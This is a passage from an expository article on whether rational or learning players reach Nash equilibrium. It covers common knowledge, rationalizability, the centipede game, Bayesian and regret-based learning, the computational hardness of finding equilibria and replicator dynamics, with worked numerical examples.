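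The survival theorems also leave out this kind of shrewdness. As Easley and colleagues point out, these models assume that traders ignore their own effect on prices. The accurate trader in the ticket example doesn't need to know what her rival believes, or even that she has a rival.

If she did know, she could do better in the short run. She owns half the wealth in the market, so when she buys yes tickets she pushes up their price. Her strategic choice would be to spend about 57 on yes instead of the 60 set by the simple Kelly rule, which would raise her average growth rate in the first period from 0.51 to 0.67 per cent. But her average lead over her rival would grow by 1.8 per cent instead of 2.0, so the Kelly rule is better for driving the rival out.

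The traders are also betting on an event that doesn't depend on what they think. Its probability stays at 0.6 however many people discover it, so an observer can estimate it by counting how often the event happens over many trials. The fugitive at the river has no fixed probability to learn, because the pursuer decides where to wait based on where he expects fugitives to cross.

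## Can perfectly rational players deduce an equilibrium?

A fugitive who crosses the river only once can't count how often pursuers wait at each bridge, but he can try to reason it out, given that the pursuer is clever and knows that the fugitive is too. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, doubted that such reasoning must lead to a Nash equilibrium, even in a game that has only one. Each player should play their part of the equilibrium only if they believe the other will do the same, which Aumann remarked will sound to many people like "a plain old circular argument".

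In this literature, a rational player maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs. Those beliefs may be false, so whether rational players can deduce an equilibrium depends heavily on what they know about one another.

### Common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows the difference with a barbecue puzzle. Suppose Ann and Bob both have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped their face.

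Both already knew what the cook told them, but before the announcement Ann couldn't rule out that Bob saw a clean face and didn't know anyone was messy. At the first ring, neither moves. Ann reasons that if her face were clean, Bob would have realised he was the messy one and wiped his face. He didn't, so she must be messy too. Bob reasons the same way, and at the second ring both reach for napkins.

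Game theorists commonly assume that the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge in this sense.

### Deleting strategies

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently showed that assumption alone leads to the set of rationalizable strategies. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987) defines a strategy as justifiable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do. The strategy is rationalizable if that belief gives weight only to strategies the other player could justify with beliefs that meet the same test.

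We can find the rationalizable strategies by deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses this game, in which Ann chooses the row, Bob chooses the column, and Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bottom is Ann's best choice if she expects Bob to play Right. But Right is strictly dominated, because Left earns Bob more whatever Ann does. Ann knows that Bob is rational, so she can cross out Right. Bottom now earns her 0 against either of his remaining choices, and Top earns her at least 1. Bob knows that she can work this out, so he can cross out Bottom. Neither player can then cross out any other choice.

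This leaves a coordination game with two options each. Top and Left is an equilibrium, and so is Middle and Centre. Suppose Ann plays Top because she expects Left, while Bob plays Centre because he expects Middle. They get 1 each instead of 3, yet neither has reasoned badly. Ann expects Left because she thinks Bob expects Top, and she thinks he expects Top because he thinks she expects Left. Bob can defend his expectation in the same way, and neither reaches a contradiction. As Bernheim concluded, rationality alone doesn't require a player to choose a Nash equilibrium strategy.

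The same reasoning applies to every finite game. If the players are rational and this is common knowledge, they use only strategies that survive repeated deletion, and any combination of the survivors is possible. The deletion must include any strategy that does worse than some mixed strategy whatever the others choose from their remaining strategies. Players then delete a strategy exactly when no belief about the others' remaining choices would make it a best response. In games with three or more players, this holds only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated.

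### The traveller's dilemma

In some games only one strategy survives. One such game is the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994. An airline has broken identical souvenirs belonging to two travellers. It asks each of them, separately, to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, each traveller receives that amount. If they differ, the traveller who claimed less receives the lower claim plus $2, and the other receives the lower claim minus $2.

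If both claim 100, both get 100. But 100 is never a best response. If you think the other traveller might claim 100, claiming 99 is better, because it earns 101 instead of 100 if she does and at least as much as claiming 100 if she doesn't. If you are sure she will claim less than 100, it is better to match the highest claim you think she might make. Rational travellers therefore rule out 100. That makes 99 the highest claim left, and they rule it out for the same reason. After 98 rounds only 2 is left, so both claim 2 and get 2.

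The conclusion follows strictly from common knowledge of rationality, but a small doubt can overturn it. Suppose you think there is a 90 per cent chance that the other traveller will claim 2 and a 10 per cent chance that she will claim 100. Claiming 2 earns you an average of 2.2, while claiming 99 earns 10.1. Claiming 99 is better whenever the chance that she claims 100 is above about 2 per cent.

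### What a common prior adds

Rational players can also hold beliefs that don't fit together. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must swerve or drive on. These are the payoffs in Aumann's version:

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 6 each | You get 2, other gets 7 |
| You drive on | You get 7, other gets 2 | 0 each |

Driving on is a best response if you think the other driver will swerve with a probability of at least two thirds. If both drivers put that probability at three quarters, both drive on and both get 0. Each driver's plan is rational given that belief, and all four outcomes of the game are rationalizable.

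Aumann limited such conflicts by assuming that players have a common prior, which means they assign different probabilities only when they have different information. He proved that if their rationality is also common knowledge, the probabilities of the outcomes form a correlated equilibrium.

The proof starts with all the situations in which a player might choose a particular action. In each one, a rational player expects the action to do at least as well as any alternative. If we average over those situations, using the common prior as weights, the action still does at least as well. This inequality defines a correlated equilibrium, and it is the same one that protected players from Nau and McCardle's bettor.

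Suppose a referee picks one of the three outcomes other than a crash, each with probability one third, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so she earns 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so she earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Both therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average. The drivers can crash in other correlated equilibria of this game, but the probability is never above one in five.

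Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial and stresses that Aumann's conclusion depends on it. Aumann defends the assumption by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing about probabilities. The traders in the ticket market, who went on betting against each other without any private information, don't meet this standard. Without a common prior, the theory rules out very little. Aumann gives an example of a zero-sum game in which both players rationally expect to win 3.

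### The conditions for Nash equilibrium

Some summaries claim more than Aumann proved. According to *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, rational players with a common prior can deduce and play a Nash equilibrium if their rationality and common prior are common knowledge. The drivers with the referee are a counterexample. They have a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, but a third of the time both swerve, and then either would have gained by driving on. Their beliefs when both swerve don't match a mixed equilibrium either, because each believes the other has a one-half probability of swerving, and the mixed equilibrium requires two thirds.

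The drivers don't know each other's beliefs. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) sets out how much of that knowledge would be enough for equilibrium. In the simplest case, every player is rational and knows what the others will do. Each then chooses a best response to the others' actual choices, so they are at a Nash equilibrium.

Aumann and Brandenburger treat a mixed strategy as one player's uncertain belief about what another will do. They call this belief a conjecture. For example, Ann may think Bob equally likely to do either of two things, even if Bob doesn't toss a coin to decide. In a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture.

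To see why, suppose Ann thinks that Bob might swerve. She knows his payoffs, what he expects of her, and that he is rational, so swerving must be a best response to what he expects. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other might take, so their two conjectures form a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Mutual knowledge is enough for this, and the players don't need a common prior.

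With three or more players, mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality still suffices for those two conditions, but the players also need a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match. In the only Nash equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. But suppose Matt thinks the coins will match three quarters of the time, while Rowena and Colin each think they will match half the time. Everyone agrees that each coin, taken by itself, is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the conjectures and everyone's rationality are common knowledge. Matt values the bet at 2.25 and takes it, so the players are not at an equilibrium.

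These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. It is harder to see how a player would come to know another's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the statistics the salesman uses to form his expectations of customers, but they don't put much weight on it. Critics object that players who choose simultaneously have no obvious way of knowing one another's choices or beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one answer, that the knowledge comes from a shared history or culture. That may well be true, but players who rely on shared history or culture haven't deduced the equilibrium from rationality.

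### The centipede game

When players move in turn, they can see some of what the others do. In the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players alternately choose whether to stop the game or pass. Here is a version with four moves:

| Who stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at move 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob, at move 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ann, at move 3 | 2 | 2 |
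| Bob, at move 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |

Backward induction solves such a game from the end. At move 4 Bob would stop, because 4 is better than 3. Ann can foresee this, so at move 3 she would stop and take 2 instead of 1. Bob can foresee that, so at move 2 he would stop and take 3 instead of 2. Ann therefore stops at move 1, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3. To reach this conclusion, Ann must know that Bob knows that she knows that he is rational, and each extra move adds another layer of knowledge.

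If Ann passes at move 1, Bob, who was sure she would stop, has to give up one of the assumptions behind that prediction. Perhaps she isn't rational, or doesn't realise that he is. But he used the same assumptions to predict that she would stop at move 3. If he now thinks she will probably pass again, he should pass too and hope to collect 4 at the end. Ann may have expected him to think this way. If so, she was right to pass at move 1, because she can stop at move 3 and get 2. Both players would then have acted rationally on their beliefs, but without common knowledge of rationality, because Bob would have been wrong about Ann.

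The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economists Philip Reny and Kaushik Basu concluded that common knowledge of rationality breaks down if the players reach a position that it rules out. Ken Binmore had argued in 1987 that players learn from surprising moves and may then change how they play.

Robert Aumann replied in 1995 with a proof that common knowledge of rationality does lead to backward induction. In his model, players have a plan for every position, including those they all know they won't reach, and each plan is judged by what the players know when the game starts. Bob's plan for move 2 therefore ignores the fact that Ann has passed. Other theorists get the same result by assuming that players expect everyone to be rational from now on, whatever has happened so far. Bob then treats Ann's pass as a slip. This is plausible after one pass, but much less so once she has passed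 twenty times.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker instead judged each choice by what the player would believe on reaching that point in the game. On this definition, common knowledge of rationality doesn't guarantee backward induction, even when the players have no conflict of interest. In a version of a game Joseph Halpern devised to illustrate this, Ann can stop, which gives them 2 each, or pass. Bob can then stop, for 1 each, or pass. If he passes, Ann chooses between 3 each and 0 each. By backward induction, both pass and get 3 each.

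But suppose Bob would take a pass by Ann as a sign that she makes mistakes. He would then stop, in case she chose 0 next. Ann knows this, so she expects only 1 from passing, and she stops to get 2. Given how Bob would respond, passing would be a mistake, so he has some reason to read it as one. Both players are rational at every position by Stalnaker's definition, and this is common knowledge, but they miss the outcome that is best for both.

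Aumann's and Stalnaker's theorems don't contradict each other, because they use different definitions of rationality at positions that nobody expects to reach. Stalnaker's definition is more useful to Bob, who has just watched Ann pass and must decide what to do next. But neither that definition nor the assumption that both players are rational determines what he should conclude from her move.

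## Can players learn an equilibrium by playing again and again?

Bob would find Ann's pass easier to interpret if he had already played her a hundred times. Experience might give players knowledge of one another that rationality alone does not. Economists often defend Nash equilibrium on these grounds. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) sums up the defence as "the players will eventually get there". Whether they do depends on the game and how they learn.

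### Rational learners

When the same players repeat a game, a strategy is a plan that specifies a move, possibly a random one, after every possible history of play. Tit for tat, for example, means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. A rational learner starts with beliefs about which strategy the other player is following and updates them by Bayes' rule after each round. She always chooses a best response to her current beliefs, taking future rounds into account.

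Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player initially assigns a positive probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. Players need to know only their own payoffs.

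A small grain is enough because Bayes' rule limits the total error. Suppose Ann gives Bob's true plan a weight of 1 in 100, and we measure the error of each forecast by relative entropy, as we did for the traders. Over the whole game, her errors add up to at most log(100) on average, or about 4.6. Forecasting 50 per cent when the true probability is 60 per cent adds 0.020 to the total, so she can expect to make that mistake at most about 230 times, however long they play.

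*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until the first defection, and then defect for ever. The best response is a plan of the same kind, cooperating until the other seems likely to defect soon and then defecting first. Each player's beliefs therefore cover what the other does, and the players end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. But if they also think the other might play tit for tat, the best response is no longer among the plans they considered, and the guarantee no longer holds.

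The theorem also requires a game without a last round. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, show that the same condition doesn't ensure approximate equilibrium in a long but finite game.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to come by

No player can learn to predict every possible opponent. Whatever method Ann uses to forecast whether Bob will go left or right, Bob could follow a plan that defeats it. Bob goes left whenever her method gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise, so her forecast is always wrong by at least one half. Ann's beliefs therefore have to leave out some plans, and these need to be plans Bob won't use.

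Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed how difficult this is. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, Ann wins when the coins match, and her plan involves no randomness. Bob could follow its evil twin, the plan that always shows the opposite side from hers. She would lose every round, although she could break even by tossing her coin. If her beliefs allowed her to recognise the twin, she would foresee the losses and change her play. Her plan can therefore be a best response only if she is convinced that she won't meet the twin. But the twin is hardly more complicated than her own plan, because a computer program for her plan needs only one extra line, which swaps heads and tails, to play the twin instead.

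If each player's beliefs cover every plan up to some level of complexity, the best response to those beliefs must be more complex than any of those plans. Each player therefore chooses a plan that the other had ruled out. Randomising doesn't avoid the problem, because a random plan is a best response only if the non-random plans it mixes are best responses too. Nachbar proved the result for matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are, and for many other games if they are impatient enough. This means open-minded beliefs can't guarantee that learning succeeds, though the result doesn't prove that learning must fail.

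Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Ann doesn't need to predict strategies that no sensible opponent would use. Suppose both players earn money only when their coins differ. A twin that always matches Ann's coin hurts itself as much as it hurts her, so she can ignore it. Norman shows that Bayesian players can therefore learn an equilibrium in many coordination games. In matching pennies, however, Bob gains whatever Ann loses, so a clever Bob would want to use the twin's strategy.

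### Unpredictable rational players

Nachbar's result concerns players who use Bayes' rule. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) found games in which rational players can't learn to predict each other by any method. In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for small prizes such as an ice cream or a milkshake, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize.

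Suppose Bob loses 1 when his coin matches Ann's. He wins 1.03 if he shows tails against her heads, and 0.98 if he shows heads against her tails. If he cares only about the current round, he randomises only when heads and tails are equally good for him, which happens when he forecasts that Ann will show heads with probability exactly 198/401. After ten rounds there are 4^10 possible histories, about a million, and his forecasting method gives one probability for each. If his payoffs could have taken any value in a continuous range, the chance that any of those forecasts makes him exactly indifferent is zero.

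The same is true of Ann, so each day both players show a definite side. If each had predicted the other correctly, the one about to lose would have switched. So at least one of them must be predicting badly. Foster and Young extend the proof to players who care about the future, and conclude that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and their play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

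Although the players' own predictions fail, an observer who counts heads and tails over a year may still find the equilibrium proportions.

### A class of players that can predict one another

Leike and colleagues nevertheless built a large class of players that has a grain of truth. The main difficulty is a regress, since Ann might predict Bob by simulating his reasoning, but his reasoning includes simulating hers. They solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the oracle.

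Such an oracle seems to invite paradox, because a program could ask it whether the program's own output is more likely to be 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program produces each output half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

The class includes every plan that an ordinary computer program can carry out. It also includes the best responses to beliefs about the class, which Nachbar's players lacked. Leike and colleagues proved that players who use Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium, even in a game whose rules they don't know at first. In Thompson sampling, a player picks one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who always choose whatever their beliefs imply is best may never approach an equilibrium, because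 they can keep avoiding an action they wrongly think is dangerous.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply a solution for known repeated games. Nachbar's result does not apply to their players because the class of plans includes random ones with no non-random counterpart in the class. Foster and Young's result does not apply because payoffs can't take arbitrary real values, and the oracle can adjust beliefs so that two actions are exactly equally good.

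However, all the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, although they speculate that people from the same culture might share something similar. A computer can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it can't determine how close it has come. The construction proves that a rich class of players can meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, which had been in doubt, but it gives little reason to expect that real players do. The construction also doesn't determine which equilibrium players reach. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, players who use Thompson sampling in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may not end up cooperating, because constant defection is also an equilibrium.

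### Fictitious play

Most players use something simpler than beliefs about complete plans. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player counts how often the other has used each action, treats those frequencies as a forecast, and plays a best response. A Bayesian would do roughly the same if she believed her opponent picked an action at random each round, with fixed but unknown probabilities.

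Here are the first eight rounds of matching pennies under this rule. Ann wins if the coins match, and both players choose heads when their counts are tied.

| Round | Bob's past heads–tails | Ann plays | Ann's past heads–tails | Bob plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | Heads | 0–0 | Heads | Ann |
| 2 | 1–0 | Heads | 1–0 | Tails | Bob |
| 3 | 1–1 | Heads | 2–0 | Tails | Bob |
| 4 | 1–2 | Tails | 3–0 | Tails | Ann |
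| 5 | 1–3 | Tails | 3–1 | Tails | Ann |
| 6 | 1–4 | Tails | 3–2 | Tails | Ann |
| 7 | 1–5 | Tails | 3–3 | Heads | Bob |
| 8 | 2–5 | Tails | 3–4 | Heads | Bob |

Bob's run of tails lasts five rounds. He then plays heads for nine rounds and tails for thirteen. Each run is longer than the last but makes up a smaller share of all the rounds played so far, so the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach one half. After 946 rounds, Bob has played tails 495 times and heads 451 times.

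Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. They also converge when the players' interests are identical. But the players aren't randomising. Bob has just shown tails 85 times in a row, and someone who noticed the pattern could have won nearly all of those rounds.

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the frequencies don't settle. One version is rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both players get 0 if they tie. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose they start with rock against paper. The loser eventually switches to scissors to beat paper, then the other player switches to rock to beat scissors, and so on through all six combinations that have a winner.

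Each player switches only after enough new rounds to outweigh the past counts, so each combination lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest spell therefore always makes up about a third of all rounds so far, and the frequencies keep swinging. Because the players never tie, they win a total of 1 every round. At equilibrium they would tie a third of the time and win a total of only two thirds per round on average.

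### Regret matching

In 2000 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published another simple rule, regret matching. After each round, a player looks back at every round in which she made the move she has just made. For each other move, she works out how much more she would have earned in total by making it in all those rounds, assuming the other players had played as they did, and divides by the number of rounds played so far. If the result is positive, she may switch to that move, with a probability proportional to the result. If she doesn't switch, she repeats her last move.

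Take the game of Chicken again. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose both start by driving on, and each driver's chance of switching is a quarter of her regret.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Ann's regret | Ann's chance of switching | Bob's regret | Bob's chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives on, gets 0 | Drives on, gets 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
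| 2 | Swerves, gets 2 | Drives on, gets 7 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/8 |
| 3 | Swerves, gets 2 | Drives on, gets 7 | −1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the crash, each driver would have earned 2 more by swerving. In this run Ann happens to switch and Bob doesn't, so by the end of round 2 Bob has driven on twice. Swerving would have earned him 2 more the first time and 1 less the second, a net gain of 1 over two rounds, so his regret is 0.5. He happens not to switch, and after round 3 he has no regret left. From then on Ann always swerves and Bob always drives on, which is a Nash equilibrium.

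They reached a Nash equilibrium here, but the rule doesn't always lead to one. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone uses it, regrets shrink toward zero and the record of past play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. This happens without a referee, because the players' choices depend on the history of play instead of a signal. In a correlated equilibrium, no player would gain on average by replacing one of her actions with another. If each outcome's probability is its share of past rounds, this condition means that no player has any regret.

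A Nash equilibrium requires more, because the players' choices must also be independent of each other. Suppose that, over many rounds, the drivers' record matches the referee's pattern: both swerve in a third of the rounds, only Ann swerves in another third, and only Bob swerves in the rest. Neither driver has any regret, just as neither could gain by disobeying the referee. But if each independently drove straight a third of the time, they would crash in one round out of nine. They never crash in this record, so their choices are not independent and the pattern is not a Nash equilibrium.

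The simpler measure of regret used for the traders compares a player's earnings with what the best single action would have earned if played every round. Keeping this regret low leads average play only to coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser pattern in which no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and always take the same action. Milionis and colleagues also cite work in which play under low-regret rules cycles or becomes chaotic from round to round, even though its averages behave well.

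### Rules that ignore other players' payoffs

Fictitious play and regret matching are both uncoupled, which means that each player adjusts based on her own payoffs and what everyone does, but not on the others' payoffs. This is realistic for competitors who keep their costs and aims secret. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule in a broad class, in which play adjusts smoothly and without randomness, leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. This is true even among games that have only one equilibrium.

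The difficulty is that players can't see each other's payoffs. If Ann is already playing her only best response, her rule must tell her to stay put, because Bob might have payoffs that put them at equilibrium, and she must do so even if his real payoffs don't. Everyone's rule is constrained in this way, and Hart and Mas-Colell constructed games in which rules that meet the constraint can't bring play to equilibrium.

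Players can do better if they remember past rounds and sometimes act at random. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that such rules can find equilibria without anyone knowing the others' payoffs. Under one of them, a player repeats her action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and her own action was a best response. Otherwise she picks at random. If some combination of definite actions is an equilibrium, the players eventually play it twice in a row and stay there. But they search blindly, so this can take a long time. With ten players, two actions each and a single equilibrium, there are 1,024 combinations, and playing the right one twice in a row takes around a million rounds.

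### How hard is an equilibrium to compute?

A computer that knows everyone's payoffs can also have trouble finding an equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has one, but his proof doesn't give a fast way to find it. In a two-player game, once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability, working out the probabilities is routine algebra. Finding those actions is harder. If each player has 50 actions to choose from, there are about 10^30 combinations to try, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

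Cleverer methods exist, but computer scientists doubt that any is fast in every game. Their evidence comes from a class of problems called PPAD. In one such problem, one-way arrows join the points of a vast network, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. We start at a point that has an arrow out but none in, and the task is to find an end of a path. Following the arrows must lead to one, because the network is finite and we can never return to a point we have visited. Returning would require a second arrow into that point, or an arrow into the start. Each step is easy, but the path may be astronomically long, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

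Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in this class, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for games with only two players. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every such path problem quickly. That would prove that P = PPAD, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly. Most researchers think the two classes are different, but no one has proved it. Close approximations to an equilibrium are just as hard to find.

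The difficulty of computing an equilibrium also limits learning. If players following simple rules always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, we could find one quickly by simulating them. So if PPAD problems are hard, every simple rule must, in some games, either fail to reach an equilibrium or take impractically long to do so.

### The impossibility theorem and the 2026 conjecture

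Milionis and colleagues asked whether players are sure to reach an equilibrium even if they have unlimited time. They considered every rule that moves players continuously through the space of mixed strategies based only on their current strategies. They proved that in some games, every such rule fails to lead players to an equilibrium from some starting points.

Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. We can shrink the space of all mixed strategies to a point without tearing it, but we can't do that to a loop because it has a hole. A rule that drew every starting point steadily into the loop would deform a space without a hole into one with a hole, which is impossible. They also proved a version for approximate equilibria that still holds when the payoffs change slightly, so it covers more than isolated examples. Neither result covers rules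 that use memory or chance, so they don't conflict with Hart and Mas-Colell's random search.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out two weaknesses in the main theorem, which Papadimitriou and Piliouras had helped to prove. First, the game in the example is degenerate, meaning that it depends on numerical coincidences in the payoffs that almost any small change would destroy. Second, the theorem uses a strong notion of convergence, under which a rule must treat all the equilibria in the loop alike. If we require only that play end at some Nash equilibrium from every starting point, some rules succeed.

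The simplest rule is to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. Biggar and colleagues also describe a more elaborate rule for non-degenerate games. It divides the space of strategies into regions, each with its own equilibrium, and blends the directions of movement near the borders so that they don't change suddenly.

The trouble with both rules is that players would need to know the equilibria to follow them. Biggar and colleagues make this precise by asking how hard it is to compute a single step. A step of the first rule points straight at an equilibrium, so computing the step gives us a line that contains one. Biggar and colleagues give a fast method for finding any equilibrium on a given line, so if players could compute the step quickly, we could find the equilibrium quickly, and P would equal PPAD. If players could quickly compute a step of the second rule, we could quickly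 test whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That would be equally surprising, because it would give fast randomised methods for a huge range of problems thought to be hard.

They conjecture that if any rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, and players can quickly compute each of its steps, then P = PPAD. The conjecture is bold because the rule is allowed to take an astronomical number of steps, so simulating it might be useless for finding an equilibrium.

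Biggar and colleagues proved a weaker result for rules that come with a measure of progress, a number that moves in one direction at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If players could quickly compute both the steps and the measure, PPAD would equal CLS, a class within it that most researchers believe is smaller. Biggar and colleagues left the full conjecture open in February 2026, but showed why a standard style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

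In that style of proof, a researcher would ask for the rule's next step at a limited number of points and use the answers to find an equilibrium. But someone could answer with the steps of an ordinary rule that anybody can compute, and afterwards produce a convergent rule that agrees with every answer, so the researcher would have learned nothing about where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues suggest giving up Nash equilibrium as the standard prediction and studying where play goes under the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common.

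### Which games can players learn?

Players can learn an equilibrium most reliably when repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only one outcome. No correlated equilibrium uses a deleted strategy, so regret matching leads to that outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, players who use regret matching will eventually claim 2 almost every time, though this may take a long time. They don't need common knowledge of rationality, or even to know that the other traveller is rational.

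Players can also learn an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, at least in their average strategies. If each player's regret is at most 0.01 a round, the exploitabilities of their average strategies add up to no more than 0.02. Computers can find equilibria of these games quickly too. But a player whose average strategy is right can still be predictable from one round to the next, as Bob was.

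When players share the same interests, they can learn an equilibrium but may get stuck in a bad one. In the game where both players get 10 for choosing A together and 1 for choosing B together, a player using fictitious play chooses B only if the other has chosen it more than ten times as often as A. Two players who both begin with B see only B, so they keep choosing it and earn 1 each in every round.

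Outside these and a few other special classes, no known rule that players could easily follow is sure to bring them to a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time. The hardest cases are games like Shapley's, in which the players' interests partly conflict and the only equilibrium is mixed. In those games, regret matching leads only to correlated equilibrium. Nau and McCardle's bettor could push players only that far too, so experience can have the same effect as the imaginary betting market if players keep track of what their other choices would have earned.

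## Does selection remove bad strategies from a population?

Regret matching requires memory and calculation, but natural selection doesn't. Even if every animal inherits its strategy and never changes it, the mix of strategies in the population will shift if animals with some strategies leave more offspring than animals with others.

### The replicator equation

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published the standard model of this process in 1978. It remains the most widely used equation in evolutionary game theory, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*. In a large population whose members meet at random, let x_i be the share that uses strategy i. Under the replicator dynamics,

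rate of change of x_i = x_i × (F_i − F̄)

where F_i is the average payoff of strategy i against the current population, and F̄ is the average payoff of everyone in it. The payoffs usually stand for offspring, but the equation also describes a kind of imitation. Each person occasionally looks at someone else at random and, if that person earns more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference.

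Suppose that strategy j strictly dominates strategy i. Dividing the equation by x_i gives the growth rate of strategy i, which is F_i − F̄. If we subtract the growth rate of strategy j, the population average cancels:

rate of change of log(x_i / x_j) = F_i − F_j

Whatever the others are doing, the right-hand side is at most −d for some fixed d > 0. The ratio x_i / x_j therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−dt). Since x_j can't exceed 1, x_i goes to zero.

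In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector always earns at least 1 more than a cooperator. If a population starts with 99 cooperators for every defector, after 10 units of time it has fewer than one cooperator for every 200 defectors. Selection has almost removed cooperation, the worse strategy for the individual, but the average payoff has fallen from about 3 to about 1.

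Once a dominated strategy has almost disappeared, strategies that did well only against it start to lose too. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain in *Evolutionary game dynamics* (2003) that the replicator dynamics also removes these strategies if every strategy is present at the start. A population playing the traveller's dilemma would end up claiming 2, as players who use regret matching do.

### Hawks and doves

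Animals of the same species usually fight without seriously injuring each other. Biologists often explained this restraint by its benefit to the species, but *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and computer simulations to show that it also benefits the individual. In the Hawk-Dove game, a simple version of such a contest, hawks fight for what they want, while doves back down from hawks and share with other doves.

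| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a dove earns 1 − h. The replicator equation becomes

rate of change of h = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h)

Hawks spread when they make up 10 per cent of the population, because they earn 1.7 and doves earn 0.9. At 90 per cent they decline, because they earn −0.7 and doves earn 0.1. From any starting mix of the two, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, which is the game's mixed equilibrium, even though no animal has reasoned about anything. Each animal then earns 0.5 on average, half of what it would earn if all were doves.

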